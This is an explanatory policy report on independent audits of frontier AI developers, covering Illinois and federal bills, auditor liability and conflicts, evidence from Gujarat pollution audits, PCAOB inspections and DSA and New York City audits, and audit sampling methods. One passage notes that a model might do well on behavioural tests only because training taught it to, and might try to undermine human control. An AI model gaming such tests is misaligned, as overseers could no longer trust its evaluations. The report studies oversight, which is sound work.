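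In the last case, the IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to look for problems. It would also encourage them to report every weakness they could think of, and Corvane's managers might then miss the one serious warning among 200 trivial ones.

An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment, such as biological testing, to specialists. They would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report. A small IVO could therefore assess a very large developer without employing every kind of expert.

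The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, how much work they can take on, what keeps others out of the market, and how independent they are of the industry. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, only about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so there might be very few IVOs to describe. The reports would not cover the market for compliance auditors.

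### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

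The injured person, or their representative, would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

Victims of a later catastrophe therefore could not sue an IVO that carelessly failed to read Corvane's security reports. Even if the IVO had lied deliberately, they could not sue it for property damage alone. For example, if a model carried out a cyberattack that cost a bank $2 billion and injured nobody, the bank could not sue the IVO. The immunity would not cover losses unrelated to a catastrophe, so Corvane could still sue an IVO that leaked its trade secrets.

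The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in their reports. However, its civil penalties for breaking the assessment rules apply to developers, so the main consequence for a dishonest IVO would be losing its license.

The case for immunity is that an IVO's possible losses are far larger than its fees. Suppose an IVO charges $2 million for a year's work and has a 1 in 500 chance of being held liable for $1 billion in damage. Its expected loss is $2 million, which is the entire fee. Insurers would find the risk hard to price because they have no past claims to study. Firms with a lot to lose might refuse the work, leaving it to firms with so little money that victims could not recover much anyway.

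The case against legal immunity for auditors is that those who can't be sued for carelessness have less reason to be careful. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the technology trade groups that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 said auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Liability also brings in insurers, who may check an auditor's methods before agreeing to provide coverage.

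Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, says the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers accountable because the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved unreliable. But the government may hesitate to use that power if there are only two or three verifiers. Accounting had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms. In 2005, federal prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of prosecuting the firm, and many observers thought they did so partly because they feared losing another large firm.

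A cap on liability would keep much of the incentive to be careful without the risk of ruin. Germany, for example, caps the liability of a listed company's financial auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence. Congress could similarly require IVOs to carry $20 million of insurance and make them liable for negligence up to that amount. The argument about enormous losses supports a cap of this kind, but not protection for an IVO that ignored evidence it had.

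Compliance auditors would not get the federal immunity. In Illinois, their liability to victims will depend mostly on ordinary negligence and fraud law. A state statute protects licensed accountants from most negligence claims by non-clients, so an accounting firm would probably face less risk than a specialist AI auditor doing the same work.

### Who could do the work now

Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. But several kinds of organization have some of the necessary skills.

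Specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, understand the technology best. But they are small, and testing a model is different from checking a year of approvals and security records. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it might not want to become a paid auditor.

The four largest accounting firms employ about 1.5 million people and already know how to check records, document their findings and manage conflicts of interest. They would need to hire or borrow experts on frontier models. Some do business with the developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 staff. A reseller earns more when the developer's product sells well, which could count as a financial interest even if the firm owns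 no shares. A large customer has a weaker conflict, but it might still worry about losing access to the product.

New organizations have fewer conflicts of interest but less experience. One is AVERI, a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to develop standards for AI audits rather than conduct them. It set out to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year.

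Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. That would be a demanding standard for an IVO judging whether safeguards are good enough. A compliance auditor needs less expertise, because most of the work is checking records. The shortage is therefore likely to affect mainly the federal IVO assessments rather than the first Illinois audits.

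### Cost and the size of the market

In their 2025 letter, the trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to audit laws was that no system existed for deciding who may audit and how.

King and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights both expect a legal mandate to draw people into auditing. King adds that the new firms would compete on reputation. The argument that a mandate would increase the supply of auditors is convincing, and the six companies in the White House accord are already adding to the demand for them.

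However, competition may not improve quality. King says developers will avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. They may also avoid one with a reputation for finding problems. Only a licensing authority could punish an IVO for being too lenient, and Illinois does not have one.

Nobody has published a reliable price for a frontier audit, but AVERI's budget allows a rough estimate. If ten people work on an audit for six months at $460,000 a year each, it costs $2.3 million. This is about what section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley cost the average company that needed an auditor's opinion. Insurance and profit would add to the price. A short check of a simple framework might cost much less.

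If ten developers needed audits, the market would be worth about $23 million a year and employ about 50 people. Finding that many qualified people in eighteen months seems feasible. But such a small market could support only a few specialist firms, and each would depend heavily on one or two clients. This makes it more important to limit how easily a developer can replace its auditor.

Governments would have costs too. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for Deloitte but could keep out a new firm with five employees. The law lets the agency charge less than the full cost, and lower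 fees for small firms would be sensible.

### Checking a proposed auditor

Suppose that Corvane considered a bid from Ormsby Assurance, a fictional company, before hiring the firm that audited it in September 2028. Ormsby employs the biologists who tested Corvane's model in May. It earns $20 million a year, including $6 million from testing for Corvane, and offers to do the audit for $1.5 million.

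| What to check | What Corvane finds | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership and loans | Neither company owns shares in the other or owes it money | Nothing |
| Payment terms | Ormsby gets half the fee when Corvane "accepts" the report | Remove the condition, because Corvane could refuse to accept criticism |
| Dependence on the client | 30% of Ormsby's income comes from Corvane | Look for a firm that depends on it less |
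| Review of its own work | The audit would cover the handling of Ormsby's own tests | Reject the bid |
| Former employees | The lead auditor sat on Corvane's safety committee until nine months ago | Ask for a different lead auditor |
| Future jobs | Ormsby's staff may join Corvane as soon as the audit ends | Add a 12-month waiting period to the contract |
| Expertise | Ormsby has biologists and a compliance lawyer, but no specialist in weight security | Require a qualified subcontractor |
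| Outside approval | No state accredits AI auditors yet | Ask for past reports and speak to other clients |
| Ability to pay for mistakes | Ormsby has $5 million of liability insurance | Ask whether the policy covers AI audits |

The Illinois Act might allow Corvane to hire Ormsby once the payment terms changed, since a testing contract is not clearly a financial interest. AB 1405's conduct rules would forbid the hire. The auditor must find out whether the May test results reached Corvane's safety committee in time. If Ormsby had delivered them late, it would have to report its own failure. Ormsby would also risk $6 million a year in testing work to earn a $1.5 million audit fee.

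Corvane could fix most of the other problems by changing the contract or the team. But ending the testing contract would not make Ormsby suitable for the 2028 audit, because Ormsby would still be auditing its own May tests. Corvane should hire another firm for 2028. It could consider Ormsby for the 2029 audit if someone else does that year's testing.

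## What is known about auditors paid by those they audit

In most industries, as in every AI audit law and bill so far, clients choose and pay their own auditors, who may go easy on a client they want to keep. This is hard to prove because outsiders usually see only the auditor's report and have nothing to compare it with. In India, economists solved this problem by having someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

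### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

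The plants hired and paid the auditors, but the system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. Plants still shopped around for lenient auditors. Those that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

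The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
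| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeated ones |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

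Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants under the new rules had cut it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants probably cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off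 its power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the new rules together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules support each other. An auditor could keep a higher fee and still skip the work if no one repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

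The evidence about two of the rules is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. The researchers did not randomize the timing, however, so something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors whose readings at a plant under the old rules had recently been repeated also seemed to become more accurate at such plants.

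The new rules did not help with missing audits. Around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, with little difference between the two groups. A two-year experiment also can't show whether the improvement would last, since the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

An AI regulator could copy the rules on assigning and paying auditors fairly directly. Learning how a frontier developer works takes time, so it would make sense to assign an auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses. Repeating an auditor's measurements is harder. Another laboratory can take a second sample of wastewater and compare it with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could as easily check whether Corvane's safety committee met before a release, but two competent biologists might disagree about whether Corvane's pathogen test was good enough.

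The small number of clients also affects how a regulator should sample. If ten AI developers were audited each year, rechecking 20% of the audits would cover only two developers. A regulator could instead recheck 20% of the findings in every audit. Suppose Corvane's auditor checks 150 commitments and wrongly passes five. A second team that rechecked 30 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of the five.

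### Inspections of accounting firms

In the United States, listed companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but a regulator inspects the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created this regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002. Its inspectors review some of each audit firm's finished audits and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years, and the board must publish a report on each inspection.

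The PCAOB has published the percentage of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence, by type of firm, for 2023 and 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 percentages for the six largest firms.

| Type of firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
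| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Eight other firms with yearly inspections | 53% | 52% | – |
| Firms in global networks, inspected every three years | 35% | 26% | – |
| Other firms inspected every three years | 67% | 61% | – |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

Deloitte and EY had the lowest fault rates in 2025, at 5% each, followed by PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they selected that year.

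These figures do not show how often auditors fail overall, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which presents the profession's side, also says a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, firms outside the global networks have much higher deficiency rates than the Big Four. This matters for AI because small new firms may do many of the audits.

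The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, and that the drop from 20% to 8% had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. The post suggests a explanation it calls speculative, which is that the board, or the SEC, which oversees it, removed some findings after the firms objected. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final version, in a confidential process.

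EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But inspectors worldwide have not found a similar improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, which inspect firms in the six largest global networks. The regulators' three-year average rate of findings rose from 30% to 33%. The US firms may have improved on their own, but outsiders can't tell, because nobody independent repeats the inspectors' work the way the colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

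Studies that compare auditors with and without inspections give better evidence that inspections work. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than those in the refusing countries to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used differences in when inspections affected companies. They found that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was subject to inspections, probably because they trusted the figures more. Neither study was randomized, but both support the idea from Gujarat that auditors do better work when someone may check it.

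Inspections can also reduce the number of auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they tended to be worse than the ones that stayed. Accounting still had enough auditors without them, but if an AI regulator drove out three weak firms, only one or two might be left.

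### The accounting regulator in 2026

The PCAOB still has the legal power to inspect and punish auditors, but it is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of its board members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reported a 2026 budget of $362.1 million. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reported that the board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of the year.

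The board has also punished fewer auditors since its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 cases against auditors completed that year before she left, and five under her temporary successor. Of the year's $17.6 million in penalties, $17.3 million came from cases completed under Williams.

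The future of the inspections is unclear. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member cites the SEC chief accountant's suggestion that inspectors might focus on firms' quality control systems and reopen fewer individual audits. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, says inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to find risky audits, which could mean inspecting more of them. The board's new quality control standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

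An AI law could protect its inspectors from similar pressure by setting a minimum number of rechecks each year and funding them with a charge on developers. Congress requires yearly inspections of the largest accounting firms, which is probably one reason those inspections have continued. The law would also need to prevent officials from quietly deleting findings, for instance by requiring them to publish each finding they withdraw and the reason.

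### Audits of very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the audits most like those planned for AI developers. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The clients are few and rich, and compliance with many of their duties is hard to measure. For example, a platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it creates for society.

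Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did most of the audits. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 of the 19 companies got an adverse or qualified overall result, though a platform can get such a result by failing on a few duties. KPMG (2026) counted 72% of all the opinions in the reports as positive, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative. A year later the figures were 79%, 15% and 6%.

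KPMG describes the change as a steady improvement, though as one of the main auditors it has an interest in the outcome. The platforms may have followed the law better, or the auditors may have become more lenient. The published reports do not show which explanation is right, because they contain only the auditors' conclusions. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined what auditors wrote about three duties concerning algorithms and note that little is known about how well the audits ensure compliance.

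In many cases the platforms also defined the benchmarks, the tests that auditors use to decide whether a platform has met a duty. A platform could thus help to decide what counted as passing, much as an AI developer will in Illinois when it writes its framework. The DSA Observatory complained in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to properly assess the risks from recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees. It welcomed the disclosure of platforms' benchmarks in some reports, since outsiders could then criticize them. AI auditors could likewise publish the test behind each conclusion, unless doing so would reveal something dangerous.

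The auditors also disagreed about how to treat matters that the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) describes how EY, Deloitte and KPMG tried to establish a norm for these cases through an industry group. FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, did not follow it and gave negative opinions on X's compliance with several duties under investigation, including its duty to manage risks to society. X hired a different auditor for the next round, while the other platforms kept theirs.

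Companies change auditors for many reasons, including price, so one case does not prove that X was punishing FTI. But critics of client-paid auditing would predict this outcome, and other auditors will have noticed it. A law could discourage such changes by fixing the auditor's term at several years, or requiring a company that dismisses its auditor to publish its reasons and the auditor's reply.

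It is difficult to tell how much regulators have used the reports. The European Commission's rules for the audits give auditors "a special role" in assessing compliance "early on". But the audits did not prompt the Commission's best-known case, an investigation of X that it opened in December 2023. It announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The reports may have helped with later stages of this or other investigations.

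Zornetta (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader set of transparency rules. Outsiders can also check some of the auditors' conclusions by opening an account on an audited platform and watching what it recommends. Nobody outside an AI company can do this with a model that the company uses only internally, so the public would depend more on the auditor.

### Bias audits of hiring software

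Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools to screen applicants to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Although the measurement is clear, the law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

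For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

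Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective auditing system, partly because it did not clearly define key terms.

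In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

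The agency relied mostly on complaints, but these were hard to file. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right agency, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The agency also made little use of its formal investigation procedures or of the technical experts in another city department.

The review shows that a regulator can miss the faults in an audit it receives. It doesn't show how many other companies should have published an audit, because all 32 in the review had done so. The agency replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one more. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the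 possible violations the Comptroller had found.

Illinois should find it easier to work out who owes an audit, because only a few companies have both a frontier model and enough revenue, and they must file a disclosure statement with the state every year. Judging the quality of the audits will be harder. New York's agency missed most of the possible faults in audits based on simple division, and an AI audit may depend on the security of model weights or the design of a biology experiment.

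### What the evidence favors

The table matches the features that seem to help with the AI laws and bills that have them.

| Feature | Evidence | Where it appears in AI laws and bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone other than the client picks the auditor | Good, but only as part of the Gujarat package | None. New York's bill (from 2029) and the FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments would limit the choice to approved auditors |
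| The auditor's pay does not come directly from the client | Good, but only as part of the Gujarat package | None so far. The FRONTIER Act leaves the rules on paying IVOs to regulators |
| Someone else rechecks a sample of the auditor's work | The best: Gujarat and the studies of accounting inspections | Apparently none |
| A bad auditor can lose its license or registration | Weak as the only safeguard, since Gujarat already had it | California's two laws, New York's bill from 2029, and the FRONTIER Act for IVOs |
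| Someone other than the client sets minimum standards | Suggestive, from the platform audits | The FRONTIER Act, if its regulations are demanding |
| The regulator knows who owes an audit and examines the reports | Suggestive, from New York City | Illinois in part: it registers large developers and receives redacted reports |

Most of the AI measures that oversee auditors rely on the threat of removing their licenses. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat for years but still invented readings, probably because nobody checked often enough to catch them. The threat would be more credible if officials regularly rechecked some of the auditors' work.

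Rechecking would also be the easiest feature to add, because developers could still choose their own auditors. If a full audit costs about $2.3 million, rechecking a fifth of its findings might cost $460,000, or $4.6 million a year for ten developers. Illinois already makes developers share the cost of running its Act and could add rechecking to what they pay. The second team would need the auditor's working papers and the developer's unredacted records, so more people would see sensitive material. Using a small team of state employees with security training would limit that risk, and unlike a private firm, the team would have no reason to compete for the developers' business.

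## Carrying out the audit

An Illinois auditor has to decide whether a large developer complied with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is in a different section, so if Corvane reported an incident two weeks late, its auditor would have to mention the delay only if the delay also broke a promise in the framework. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would be narrower, covering only the framework.

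For very large developers, the U.S. House of Representatives bill adds the IVO assessment, in which the IVO determines whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to consider how likely and how large the benefits and the risk are.

### Compliance and adequacy

Corvane could pass the audit and fail the assessment on the same evidence. In the pathogen trial described earlier, each group has 40 people, and a gap of 10 percentage points triggers further safeguards. Suppose 11 people succeed with the model and 8 with the search engine, a gap of 7.5 points, and Corvane releases the model without further safeguards.

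The compliance auditor confirms that Corvane tested the right version, recalculates the gap and finds that the company kept its promise. The IVO asks how far the measured gap could be from the true one. With only 40 people in each group, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the true gap could be as large as 26 points. The IVO reports that the trial was too small to justify the release and recommends a bigger trial.

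The IVO would then have to weigh the model's risks against its benefits, which is much harder. For example, a model might speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year. One expert might think there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that it contributes to an attack that kills 20,000 people, which is 200 deaths a year on average. Another might put the chance at 1 in 10,000, or 2 deaths a year on average. The first expert would conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the second would conclude the opposite. There is no record of past attacks that could show whose estimate is closer.

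This lack of agreed measures is the main argument against adequacy assessments. Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of the model's behavior may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She adds that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. An IVO that had to deliver a verdict every six months might give confident answers that nobody could justify.

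Compliance is easier to establish, because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on whether a committee met. But a compliance audit can reward a weak plan. If the small trial satisfies its auditor, Corvane has no reason to pay for a larger one next year that might reveal a problem. A catastrophe would also do just as much harm if the company had kept all its promises.

An assessor can often find specific faults without settling the overall risk, so the case against adequacy assessments is weaker than it looks. The IVO needed only ordinary statistics to show that Corvane's trial was too small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify a company's claims and also evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions about risk and publish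 as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly to a company. Illinois could start by having auditors list specific weaknesses alongside their compliance findings, without requiring a verdict on the overall risk.

### Listing the commitments

Corvane's auditors start by reading every version of the framework that applied during the year and noting the dates. They then break the text into separate commitments, perhaps 150 of them. For each commitment, they write down what evidence should exist and how they will test it.

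| Commitment | Evidence | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safety committee reviews test results before every release | Minutes and release logs | Compare the dates for every release |
| The filter blocks at least 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 dangerous requests | Test log | Run the test again |
| A person approves every change that a model makes to the monitoring software | Thousands of approval records | Check a random sample |
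| Corvane seeks outside advice "where appropriate" | None that could reveal a breach | Record the promise as untestable |

The auditors also list the duties that come from the Act itself. To check the ban on misleading statements, for example, they have to compare Corvane's public summaries with the full test results.

### Agreeing on access

Before collecting evidence, the auditors must agree with the company on what they may see and what they may take away. The laws differ more on this than on most other parts of the audit.

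| | Illinois General Assembly | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer must open up | "All materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| When | No rule | In good time | In good time, on request |
| Limits the developer may set | Security rules, including limits on notes and copies, and review on its premises | The same | Only reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
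| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly, though it must describe the information reviewed | Not expressly, though it must describe the information reviewed | Yes, if they are material |

The word "materials" is a weakness in the Illinois clause, because a developer could hand over every document and still refuse to let the auditors interview anyone or look at its release software. The auditors could reply that no competent audit is possible without interviews, and that the Act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Writing the interviews into the contract would be simpler.

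The limits on note-taking could do more damage. In the United States, the auditors of listed companies must keep enough documentation for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what they did and why. An auditor who leaves an AI developer's building without notes can't meet that standard, and nobody could recheck the work later. The Illinois clause allows "restrictions" on notes but, unlike the federal bill's provision for IVOs, doesn't require them to be reasonable or narrow. Corvane and its auditors could agree to keep the working papers on a computer in Corvane's offices that only the auditors can unlock. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that officials might want such papers, because it exempted them from freedom of information requests if they reach the state.

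Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an auditor with several clients holds secrets from all of them and may have a much smaller security team than any of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

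METR also limits what its own staff know. Its rules, as it described them in February 2026, sort information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the harm that one careless or dishonest employee can do. It also leaves fewer colleagues who can question the researchers' conclusions, so for each audit, a firm should give access to at least one senior reviewer who did none of the original work.

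Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze information too sensitive to share directly. That could work well for searching millions of log entries. But if the developer's own model wrote the summaries, the auditors would be relying on the system whose risks they were examining.

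### Interviews, records and repeated tests

Corvane's auditors interview staff before they read most of the records, because the interviews show them which records to ask for. They talk to the people who run the tests as well as the managers who wrote the framework, and they ask committee members separately how the last few releases happened. One member mentions that the chair approved the May release by phone, which leads the auditors to the minutes and the late meeting. The auditors include the call in their report as an explanation for the breach, but it does not count as the committee review that the framework promised.

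The auditors should also ask whether anyone has objected to a release and what happened next. If a company has approved 40 releases with no recorded objections, its testing team may be very good, or its committee may approve whatever it receives.

Auditors can easily repeat some tests. According to Corvane's log, its filter failed to block 12 of the 2,000 dangerous requests, within the limit of 20. The auditors send the same requests to the version that customers use and count 15 failures. A difference of three is unremarkable, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. If they had counted 45, they would suspect that Corvane had tested a different version or changed the filter afterwards.

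Repeating the pathogen trial would require 80 new volunteers and several weeks, so the auditors recalculate the result from the original data and check who took part. They could also write 500 new dangerous requests to test whether the filter works beyond the fixed set. Brundage and colleagues favor giving auditors this freedom, so that they do more than confirm results on measures the company picked. In a pure compliance audit, however, it would not be a breach if the filter failed on the new requests, because Corvane made a promise only about the fixed set.

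### How many records to check

Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year and 2 of them broke its framework. An auditor checks 10, chosen at random. The chance that the first faulty decision is among the 30 that the auditor leaves out is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the remaining 39 decisions are also left out, so the chance of missing the second one too is 29/39:

30/40 × 29/39 = 0.56

The auditor therefore misses both faulty decisions 56% of the time. A larger sample helps surprisingly slowly.

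| Decisions checked, out of 40 | Chance of missing both faulty ones |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 31 | 5% |
| 40 | 0% |

Sampling makes little sense for a small number of important decisions. If two of 40 decisions were flawed, an auditor would have to check 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, and might as well check all 40.

Random sampling makes more sense for routine records. Suppose Corvane's staff approved 20,000 changes that models made to its monitoring software. If 5% of the approvals were faulty, the chance that 59 records chosen at random were all sound would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if the auditors check 59 records, the minimum for this test, and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 5%. To reach the same conclusion even if they find one fault, they must plan from the start to check 93. To show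 with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need 299 records without a fault.

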